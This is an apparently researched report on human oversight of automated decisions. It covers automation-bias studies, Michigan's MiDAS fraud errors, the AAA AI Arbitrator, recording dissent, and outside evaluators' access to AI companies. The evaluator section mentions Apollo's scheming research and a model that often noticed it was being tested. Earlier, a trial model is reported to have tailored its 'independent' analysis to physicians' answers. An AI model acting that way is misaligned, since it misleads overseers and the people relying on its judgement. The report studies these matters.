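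The questions had known answers. The danger is probably greater when evidence conflicts, because a verifier that takes one side can cite a real passage that supports it. The reviewer will find the citation accurate and may not look for the passage that supports the other side.

Published rates of automation bias can understate how often reviewers follow bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing software's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the software's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the software was right or agreed with the expert, so there was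 no bad advice to follow. The same calculation for the dermatology study gives 17 of 736, or 2%, although physicians who could have been misled were misled 35% of the time. An institution that wants to know how well its reviewers resist bad advice needs a rate like the 35%, which counts only cases where the reviewer could have been misled.

Time pressure left the tissue experiment's 7% rate unchanged, but the mistakes became larger.

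Reviewers do better in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance in cases where a claimant asks to win because the defendant never responded, and the reviewer must check that the claimant's papers meet a series of requirements. People with AI assistance generally did better than either people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. One plausible reason is that reviewers could check separate points against a document. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase it. A verifier that links each finding to a specific page is therefore easier to review than one that gives an overall impression of fraud.

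### Judging before or after seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see the software's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

A randomised trial found no overall advantage in having physicians answer before consulting a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and an adapted version of GPT-4. One group consulted the software from the start. The other answered first, then read the software's analysis and a comparison of it with their own answers, and could revise. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps.

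The group that saw the software first scored 85%, and the group that answered before seeing it scored 82%. This difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from about 2 points in the second group's favor to nearly 8 in the first's. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the first group did better by about 9 points. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the software, so both arrangements helped. The paper gives the software's score alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another.

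This is evidence against an average gain from judging first. It is weaker evidence about whether judging first protects against bad advice, because the trial measured total scores with a system whose advice was usually good. An institution worried about a few serious errors needs the results from the cases where the software was wrong.

In the trial, the physicians also seemed to influence the software. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it had adapted its supposedly independent analysis to that answer. The reliable fix is to run the verifier before anyone enters a human opinion.

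Another option is to show the reviewer the software's evidence but hide its conclusion. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated statements on which a model's confidence was no higher than 0.62, the sort of case an institution would pass to a person. Some saw search results and a list of evidence, but no verdict. When the hidden verdict was correct, this group was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% in the baseline condition. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as the baseline. This was the only form of assistance tested that improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong.

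### Does a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 40 such policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because a nominal human check lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

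Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to examine both.

One reply is that people can oversee machines, even though they often fail at it. The reviewers of default judgments caught most of the software's mistakes, and even a reviewer who catches half of 100 false fraud findings spares 50 people a false accusation. Another reply is to design institutions for unreliable overseers. Johann Laux, writing in 2023 about the EU's AI Act, proposed starting from distrust of the overseers and adding safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and legal accountability. Some people would also defend human review for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody to answer for the ruling.

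These replies weaken Green's first claim more than the second. Catching half of the false findings is worthwhile if the agency was going to use the software anyway. It is a poor result if the promise of review persuaded legislators to approve software they would otherwise have rejected, because without the software, the other 50 people would not have been accused. Green's requirement of evidence covers both cases, because an agency that has measured its reviewers' performance can state how many errors they will miss.

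### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had strong reasons to automate. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Its new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud.

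Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged people for possible fraud. It sent them questionnaires through a mailbox on the benefits website, which former claimants might have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply. A letter then told them they had been charged with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. As under Robodebt, someone who did not respond could owe money based on a data mismatch.

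MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate is for determinations made by the computer. Government Technology reports that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup, from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings made with some human involvement, which had a lower but "still significant" error rate.

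Human involvement may have reduced the errors, and more of it might have reduced them further, but the difference in error rates doesn't establish either. Nobody assigned cases at random to the computer or to staff, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of fraud findings based on a data mismatch are wrong, compared with 30% of those based on a document from an employer. If staff mostly handle the second kind, their findings will be wrong much less often, even if they approve everything the software proposes.

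"Some human involvement" could also mean anything from entering a form to investigating a case. The reviews covered only accusations of fraud, so they don't show how often either process missed real fraud. The comparison does show that involving a person was not enough to make the findings reliable.

In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would begin to double-check MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better. Double-checking has limited value if the accused person never saw the questionnaire, because the employee then reviews a file that contains only the agency's side.

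### From submissions to award with the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, offers a much more careful arrangement. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree on a private adjudicator, whose decision, called an award, is usually binding. In November 2025, the AAA introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and has since opened it to commercial cases.

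Both sides have to opt in to arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The parties then take turns filing arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days for each submission. There is no hearing, and neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions. The software picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, and the association replaces any arbitrator a party objects to on grounds such as bias.

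| Stage | What the software produces | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties |
| Case summary | An account of the dispute, with a timeline and the main issues | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
| Issues and analysis | A list of key issues, then an analysis of each | The arbitrator |
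| Draft award | A proposed result with brief reasons, including any damages and costs | The arbitrator, who may approve, edit or rewrite it |
| After signature | Nothing further | The arbitrator, but only for clerical, typing or calculation errors |

The first two checks are valuable because each side knows its own case and has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the summary. But they can't catch bad reasoning because, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the software summarises a delivery record correctly but misjudges its legal effect, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award becomes final.

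The arbitrator has some influence before the draft exists. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains that the arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments and confirms the structure the software will use for its legal analysis. But the rules don't require the arbitrator to record a view of the outcome before seeing the proposed one. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

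The American Arbitration Association's descriptions of the arbitrator's role differ in emphasis. Under its rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human arbitrator revises "as needed". On its website, the association says that a human always decides the outcome. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting deficiencies. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), arbitrators receive special training, and the association's general guidance from March 2025 tells arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources.

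It is much less clear how thoroughly arbitrators review the submissions and the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how deep this review must be. The rules don't set a minimum reading time or require the association to publish how often arbitrators change a draft's result, which would be the most helpful figure. Pipkin, in *From Skeptic to Steward*, describes testing the system in 2025 and coming to trust it, but gives no rate of errors or revisions.

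The price adds to the doubt. If $1,500 of the fee went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour (both figures are invented), it would pay for less than four hours. That might be plenty for a dispute over one invoice but far too little for a contested delay on a building site. The association advertises savings of 35% to 45%, and cheaper arbitration helps small contractors who could not otherwise afford to bring a claim.

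In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), New York lawyer Omer Er warned that the human arbitrator could become "a passive endorser" of the software's output. A losing party would find this hard to prove, because a party that never sees the AI Arbitrator's draft can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such overreliance without glaring signs such as invented citations.

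### Safeguards that an institution can test

The AAA or a benefit agency could have the reviewer enter a provisional answer before seeing the software's verdict. The system should lock that answer and then ask for a reason whether the reviewer keeps it or changes it. The main drawback is the added time. If an independent reading takes 15 minutes and checking a draft takes five, 100 cases take 25 hours instead of about eight. A hurried reviewer can also enter a careless first answer and wait for the software's verdict. Before requiring this step in every case, an agency can randomly assign reviewers to answer before or after seeing the verdict in some cases and compare the results, with a separate count for cases in which the software was wrong.

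An agency can directly measure how much reviewers over-rely on the machine by planting errors. It takes closed cases whose correct result it knows, attaches a wrong machine verdict, and mixes them into the queue. It must stop the resulting rulings from reaching a real applicant. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The agency should also include correct verdicts that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

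A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches seven of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, while catching 70 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 60% to 79%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, or become more alert because planting makes errors more common than usual. The agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Cases with inconclusive evidence are especially hard to plant, since the correct answer may be that neither side has proved its claim.

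A minimum standard would give each reviewer the original documents, the affected person's reply and a way to request more evidence. The software can block a decision until the reviewer has opened the decisive documents. However, a reviewer may open a document without reading it, and a file assembled by software may lack evidence the software missed. The agency can test whether reviewers notice such gaps by removing an important document from some closed cases and counting how many reviewers ask for it. It can also require the system to show the strongest evidence on each side, so that the reviewer sees more than a persuasive citation.

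The easiest safeguard is to monitor how often reviewers override the verdict, but this rate is hard to interpret without the verifier's error rate. Suppose again that the verifier is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If reviewers override only five verdicts, they have corrected at most 5% of the errors, and the agency has good reason to investigate. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching more errors. A reviewer who corrects 70 errors and wrongly overrides 18 correct verdicts has an override rate of 8.8%, but so does one who overrides 88 verdicts at random and corrects only about nine errors.

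A reviewer's agreement with the machine is also ambiguous. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first decision already matches the advice, because the person may have reached the same conclusion independently. The agency can identify these cases only if it records reviewers' first answers, which also let it count how often the verdict changed a reviewer's mind. It can later check a random sample to establish whether the changes were for the better. Setting a target for overrides would make this count unreliable, because staff could meet the target by rejecting a few verdicts without examining them.

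## Recording the decision and the disagreement

The decision record has to keep every judgment in its original form, with enough context for someone unfamiliar with the case to understand it. A benefit agency that has its reviewers answer before they see the automated result will learn little from those answers if the case system later replaces them with the final ruling.

### What belongs in the record

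| Entry | What to store |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, with dates and amounts, and a separate line for each part that could get its own answer |
| Standard | The standard of proof, who bears the burden, and the default outcome |
| Evidence | A copy of each item and the date it arrived, plus anything that somebody asked for and did not get |
| Machine | The version and instructions, the passages it received, its verdict before and after any validation rules, and its confidence |
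| First judgments | Each person's answer, before discussion and before they saw the machine's verdict, and the time they entered it |
| Ruling | The result, the date, the reasons and the person who made it |
| Override | The machine verdict that a person rejected, and why |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, on which point, and what they would have decided |

The exact wording of the question matters because the same answer can fit more than one question. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, a record containing only "no" would not show whether the voters had ruled on the sale itself or on when anyone could prove it.

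The evidence entry needs copies of the evidence, because web pages change. It also needs the date each item arrived, so that nobody blames an adjudicator who ruled in March for overlooking a payslip that arrived in June. Failed requests for evidence should be recorded too, so that a later reader can see, for example, that a customer was sent a letter and never answered it.

The software's output should be stored, because running the software again may not reproduce it. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests can produce different verdicts, and the supplier may no longer offer the same version after a few years.

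Recording all this takes time. For a parking fine, software can fill in everything except the reviewer's first answer and a sentence of reasons, while a child-protection case justifies a full account from each participant. The record also shows how each reviewer voted, which a manager could use against people who disagree too often. An agency can reduce that risk by replacing names with codes and letting only its auditors match codes to names.

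### What a bare verdict leaves out

Suppose three reviewers each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right, their errors are independent, and true and false claims are equally common. If all three accept a claim, the probability that it is true is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. If two accept it and one rejects it, the probability is 0.384 / (0.384 + 0.096), or 80%. A file that records only the verdict contains "accepted" in both cases. If the standard of proof is 90%, the split panel should not have accepted the claim, but nobody could tell that from the file.

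More is lost when the outvoted member was right that the evidence was inconclusive. Xu could find such cases among the language models only because the study kept their separate votes.

Recording only the verdict also hides the cause of a mistake. Two files can end with the same mistaken finding of fraud for different reasons. If the reviewer first judged the applicant honest and then deferred to the machine, the agency needs to protect its reviewers' independence. If the reviewer suspected fraud from the start, better evidence or training is more likely to help.

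### Why averages erase disagreement

If ten people rate a statement on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true) and all choose 3, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if five choose 1 and five choose 5, although in that case nobody thought the statement was half true. Majority labels also hide disagreement, since votes of ten to zero and six to four both become "supported".

Researchers who build test sets often treat such disagreement as error and remove it. Xu cites two papers that argue against this. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that people's disagreements about what a text implies persist when researchers collect more ratings and vary the context. They proposed comparing software with the whole spread of human answers. In 2022, Barbara Plank extended the argument to how researchers collect data and train models.

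The choice can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose that six of ten reviewers label a claim "supported", three "conflicting" and one "refuted". Verifier A gives those labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and verifier B gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A common score is the sum of the squared differences between a verifier's probabilities and the target, so lower is better.

| Target | Verifier A | Verifier B |
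|---|---|---|
| Majority label only (1, 0, 0) | 0.004 | 0.260 |
| Reviewers' distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.202 | 0 |

A developer who scores verifiers against majority labels will choose verifier A, even though it gives a probability near 1 to an answer that four of the ten reviewers rejected.

The distribution gives a careless click the same weight as a considered answer. It is also only a rough estimate when there are ten reviewers. If six of them choose "supported", the share among all similar reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The share of votes is also not the probability that the claim is true. In the example with three reviewers, two votes out of three meant a probability of 80%.

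The practical solution is to store one row for each judgment, with the case, a code for the reviewer, the label, the confidence, the reason, the time, and whether it came before or after discussion. The agency can calculate a majority or an average from these rows at any time, whereas storing only the summary would lose the individual judgments. The reason helps distinguish a reviewer who missed a page, which the agency should correct, from one who read the claim differently, which it should keep on record. Xu took this approach in the unfinished check of AVeriTeC's labels and reported the reviewers' disagreement before discussion as a measurement.

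### Disagreement in an audit file

Auditors have unusually detailed rules for recording decisions and disagreement. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, found and concluded. The file must identify who did and reviewed each piece of work, and when. On significant matters it must also include information that contradicts the final conclusion, so the team must keep a letter that contradicts its conclusion even if it decides the letter is mistaken.

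The standard requires the team to document any disagreement over the final conclusions on significant accounting or auditing questions, along with the basis for settling it. A member who still disagrees should document that. In PCAOB standards, "should" means that auditors must comply unless they can show that they achieved the same aim in another way.

The team has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, and must keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, it may add material but not delete any, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If an inspector later finds a gap, the auditor's oral explanation alone is not enough to prove the work was done.

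International Standard on Auditing 220, used in many countries outside the United States, puts more weight on settling disagreements. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, may not date the report until the team has resolved its differences of opinion under the firm's procedures. The partner must also make sure that the conclusions are documented and carried out. Resolving a difference can't sensibly require everyone to agree, because one stubborn junior could then block any report. But a firm that treats resolution as final might file the agreed conclusion and leave out the objection. The American rule protects dissenters better because it expects them to write down their objections.

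Investors normally see none of this, since the published report contains a single opinion. They may learn more when a listed American company changes auditor. The company must report the change to the SEC, normally within four business days, and disclose any serious disagreements with the outgoing auditor from the last two financial years and the months since. A disagreement counts as serious if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if it had been left unresolved, so the company must disclose even disputes that were resolved to the auditor's satisfaction.

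A company that changes auditors must ask the outgoing auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of any disagreement, and must file the letter as well as the account. Readers then have statements from two parties with different interests. Most such filings report no disagreement, which could mean that there was none or that both sides preferred not to disclose it.

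### Intelligence analysts and nuclear inspectors

American intelligence agencies often have to give policymakers a joint assessment when they disagree. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, analysts should tell readers about significant differences between agencies. National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint assessments, often name the dissenting agency.

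The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons included such dissents. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate, and the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. A public version released that month acknowledged that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their agencies, so its readers could not learn that the doubters included the department with the government's leading enrichment experts. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

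The agencies recorded the dissent properly, but the public summary left out the detail that gave it weight. An institution that withholds a dissenter's name should at least state their expertise whenever it summarises the case.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has given individual employees two ways to disagree formally. If a document needs an employee's approval, the employee can refuse it and attach reasons, which managers have to answer before the document goes ahead. An employee who objects to an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that took no part in the original decision examines the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal.

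Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that it could withstand stronger earthquakes from nearby faults. The commission rejected his argument in 2014, shortly after the Associated Press reported on the confidential document. The commission may well have been right, but the procedure obliged it to answer him in writing, which a conversation with his supervisor would not have done.

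### Signed, unnamed and secret dissents

Judges on the highest courts of the United States and the United Kingdom sign their dissents. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords considered a wartime regulation that let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to believe was dangerous. Four of the five judges held that the minister's own belief was enough. Lord Atkin dissented, holding that a court could ask whether reasonable cause existed. Some of his colleagues reportedly shunned him afterwards. Almost 40 years later, Lord Diplock said in another House of Lords case that Atkin had been right.

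The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment and keeps its judges' votes secret. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), argue that an international court can have at most two of three features: independent judges, judges who must answer to governments for reappointment, and visible individual votes. The EU court's judges serve renewable six-year terms, so a judge who signed a dissent against their own government could lose the post. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights can publish dissents and serve a single nine-year term.

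Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and accounts, describes minority views without naming the members who hold them. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, for example, it reported that a minority would also have found that his posts broke the rule on inciting violence. This practice shows readers the argument and gives members some protection from angry politicians, but readers cannot tell whether the same few members dissent every time or whether a dissenter knows the country concerned.

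Anonymity can also fail to protect adjudicators. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body kept individual members' opinions anonymous, but in 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one member, Seung Wha Chang, citing rulings by panels on which he had sat.

### What publication changes

Supporters of published dissent expect it to make the majority work harder and to help later adjudicators correct mistakes. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) reports some support for the first expectation. In American federal courts, majority opinions were longer when a judge had dissented, though length is a crude measure of care. The results on correction are discouraging, because later courts rarely cited dissents. Cases like *Liversidge*, where later judges accepted the dissent, are famous partly because they are unusual.

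Opponents fear that publicity makes members less frank. The US Federal Reserve provided a natural test in 1993, when its interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement in the meetings, despite the delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse the same change and found that members, especially newer ones, prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The benefit from preparation appeared to be larger than the harm from conformity.

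Evidence on whether dissent weakens a ruling's authority is also mixed. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott (2009) showed people reports of US Supreme Court decisions and found that participants accepted unanimous decisions more readily. Michael Salamone (2014) found that a dissent could make some rulings more acceptable to people who disliked the result, perhaps because it showed that somebody had argued their side. Neither experiment involved people who had just lost their own case.

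An institution can preserve every dissent without publishing any. The main argument against even a private record is that a losing party's lawyer may one day obtain it, which gives cautious staff a reason to write nothing. That risk is real, but losing the objection altogether seems worse. Whether to publish is a harder choice and depends a good deal on who can dismiss the dissenter. A judge with a secure term can sign a published dissent, but a coded entry that outside auditors can read is safer for a caseworker on a temporary contract.

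### Who controls a disputed AI safety finding

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine unreleased models and internal safeguards. The company owns most of the evidence, so if the two sides disagree, its rights over publication determine how much of the disagreement the public can see.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to submit some of its earlier reports to companies for approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which companies could redact their private information but had no right to approve the final report. They could also leave the project silently before approving any of their private information for use, so a reader can't distinguish a company that never took part from one that withdrew partway through.

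In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic's other evaluators will get less access. Those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish, so Anthropic can delay or stop their reports. One of them is SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

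In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They are the most useful for comparison because they directly address disputed findings.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a finding | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
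| Redacting | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Disclosing the redactions | METR may publicly question them without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms vary by assessor. For example, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

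Apollo cannot publish what it learned from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee's offhand remark can be wrong. But an employee who thinks a safeguard doesn't work may be the most important dissenter at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm that employee's account.

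OpenAI also controls many of the assessors' conversations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company selects which staff Apollo can interview. OpenAI must also be involved before the assessors have a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for such arrangements.

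For a report dated 5 November, METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's models were improving, under an arrangement separate from the October one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

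Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the details.

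METR limited the damage by listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. Any institution that redacts decision records could do the same, and could also have an outsider check the redactions. METR (2025) checked the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

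Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own researchers disagreed about the November findings. Without each researcher's separate estimate, readers can't tell whether a range of 1.3 to 3 comes from a team whose members are all unsure or from two camps with firm but different views.

Evaluators sometimes accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it, and a record of the conclusion alone omits that disagreement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate, and relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Among other faults, a staff survey had too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR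 published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original.

The record should also show when an evaluator declines to rule, and why, so that nobody mistakes the abstention for a clean result. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes the same model in its list of assessments, but notes that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. According to Anthropic's published report on the model, the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments.

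### A record for a €2 million receivable

A hypothetical Dutch machine maker has shares listed in New York, so AS 1215 applies to its audit. Its accounts at the end of its financial year, 30 June 2026, include €2 million owed by a dealer for eight machines. The auditors treat any error above €250,000 as material. They wrote to the dealer three times to confirm the debt and received no reply. When a customer doesn't answer, auditors have to look for other evidence.

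The completed record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 30 June 2026 the dealer owed the company €2,000,000 for eight machines. Whether the dealer can afford to pay is a separate claim with its own record. |
| Standard | Enough reliable evidence for reasonable assurance. The firm's own rule also requires at least one item from outside the company. Management has to support the figure. If it remains unproved, the auditors consider a qualified opinion. |
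| Evidence on 4 September | Order, invoice and signed delivery note, all from the company's files. Three unanswered requests to the dealer. |
| Machine | Document-matching tool, version 4.2, run on 3 September with the order, invoice and delivery note. Verdict "supported", confidence 0.94. No validation rule changed it. |
| First judgments, 4 September | Entered separately, before either auditor saw the tool's verdict. Auditor A: not enough evidence, 65% likely to be true. Auditor B: supported, 90%. |
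| Override, 7 September | Partner C rejects the tool's clearance because all its evidence came from the company, and asks for more work. |
| Later evidence | 18 September: the bank confirms directly that the dealer has paid €600,000. 22 September: the carrier confirms directly that it delivered eight machines to the dealer on 24 June. |
| Ruling, 28 September | Partner C: supported at €2,000,000. Two outside sources agree with the company's documents, and the contract gives the dealer no right to return machines. |
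| Dissent, 28 September | Auditor A: not enough evidence, now 80%. Delivery and part payment would look the same if a side agreement let the dealer return unsold machines. A would have telephoned the dealer's finance director before signing. |

Auditor A's objection concerns the terms of the sale. If the dealer could return machines, the company might not have been entitled to record the whole sale, and the debt could be overstated by up to €1.4 million, more than five times the materiality threshold. The documents the tool compared would be the same whether or not the dealer had that right, so its confidence of 0.94 reflects how well they match and has little bearing on A's question.

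Partner C had reasons to go ahead. The contract was clear, money had arrived, and an auditor who insisted on ruling out every possible secret agreement would never sign a report. Even so, a phone call would have taken little effort, and a reviewer of the file could fairly ask why nobody made it.

If the firm had kept only the verdicts, the file would contain "supported" from both the software and the partner, with no record of A's doubt or the two weeks of extra work. The partner would appear to have simply accepted the software's answer, and the firm's count of overrides would omit this case.

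The firm releases its report on 30 September and closes the file on 14 October. On 12 November the dealer pays the remaining €1.4 million. Auditor B adds a note of the payment, with the date, B's name and the reason for adding it, and leaves A's dissent unchanged.

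## Handling appeals and auditing the procedure

A good decision record lets someone else check the ruling. The losing party can ask for that check by appealing, and the institution can audit its own cases, including those nobody complained about. Appeals correct individual rulings but are a poor measure of how often an institution is wrong.

### What an appeal needs

People can't appeal a ruling they don't know about, so notice has to reach them somewhere they still look. It also has to give the reasons for the ruling and the deadline for appeal. In May 2026 Fran Ñurinda, a journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-rental project. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Meta did this after suspending a linked Facebook account, and its email about the Facebook account gave no specific reason. The appeal link led to a message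 that Meta was reviewing Ñurinda's documents, although Ñurinda had not submitted any. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a clear and specific statement of reasons, which Meta says it provides.

The appellant needs access to the record too, because a reason such as "income mismatch" is hard to answer without the figures behind it. Someone who did not make the first decision should hear the appeal. If software made that decision, running the same model again on the same file is not an independent review. The Act already forbids purely automated answers to platform complaints.

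Finally, an appeal needs a rule on new evidence. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, the Commission made commitments from Meta binding on 30 November 2026, and the company has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that Meta should explain who will review those files and how much of the review it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

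Courts differ on how much new evidence they allow on appeal. Since *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), English civil appeal courts have generally asked whether the party could have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence, whether it would probably have had an important influence on the result, and whether it is credible. This gives parties a reason to present everything at the trial. EU asylum appeals are more open to new evidence. A court or tribunal must fully examine both the facts and the law, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026), and it considers the danger to the applicant as it stands at the time of the appeal. A benefit agency should probably be closer to the asylum model, since most applicants have no lawyer and may not learn which document mattered until they read the refusal.

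### Wrong, or reasonable at the time

Suppose the agency refuses a claim in March because an employer has reported wages for the applicant, and in June the employer admits that it reported the wrong person. The ruling was wrong, but a careful caseworker would have made it on the evidence then in the file. If another caseworker approves a claim without opening the file, the agency should worry about that ruling even if the applicant happens to be eligible.

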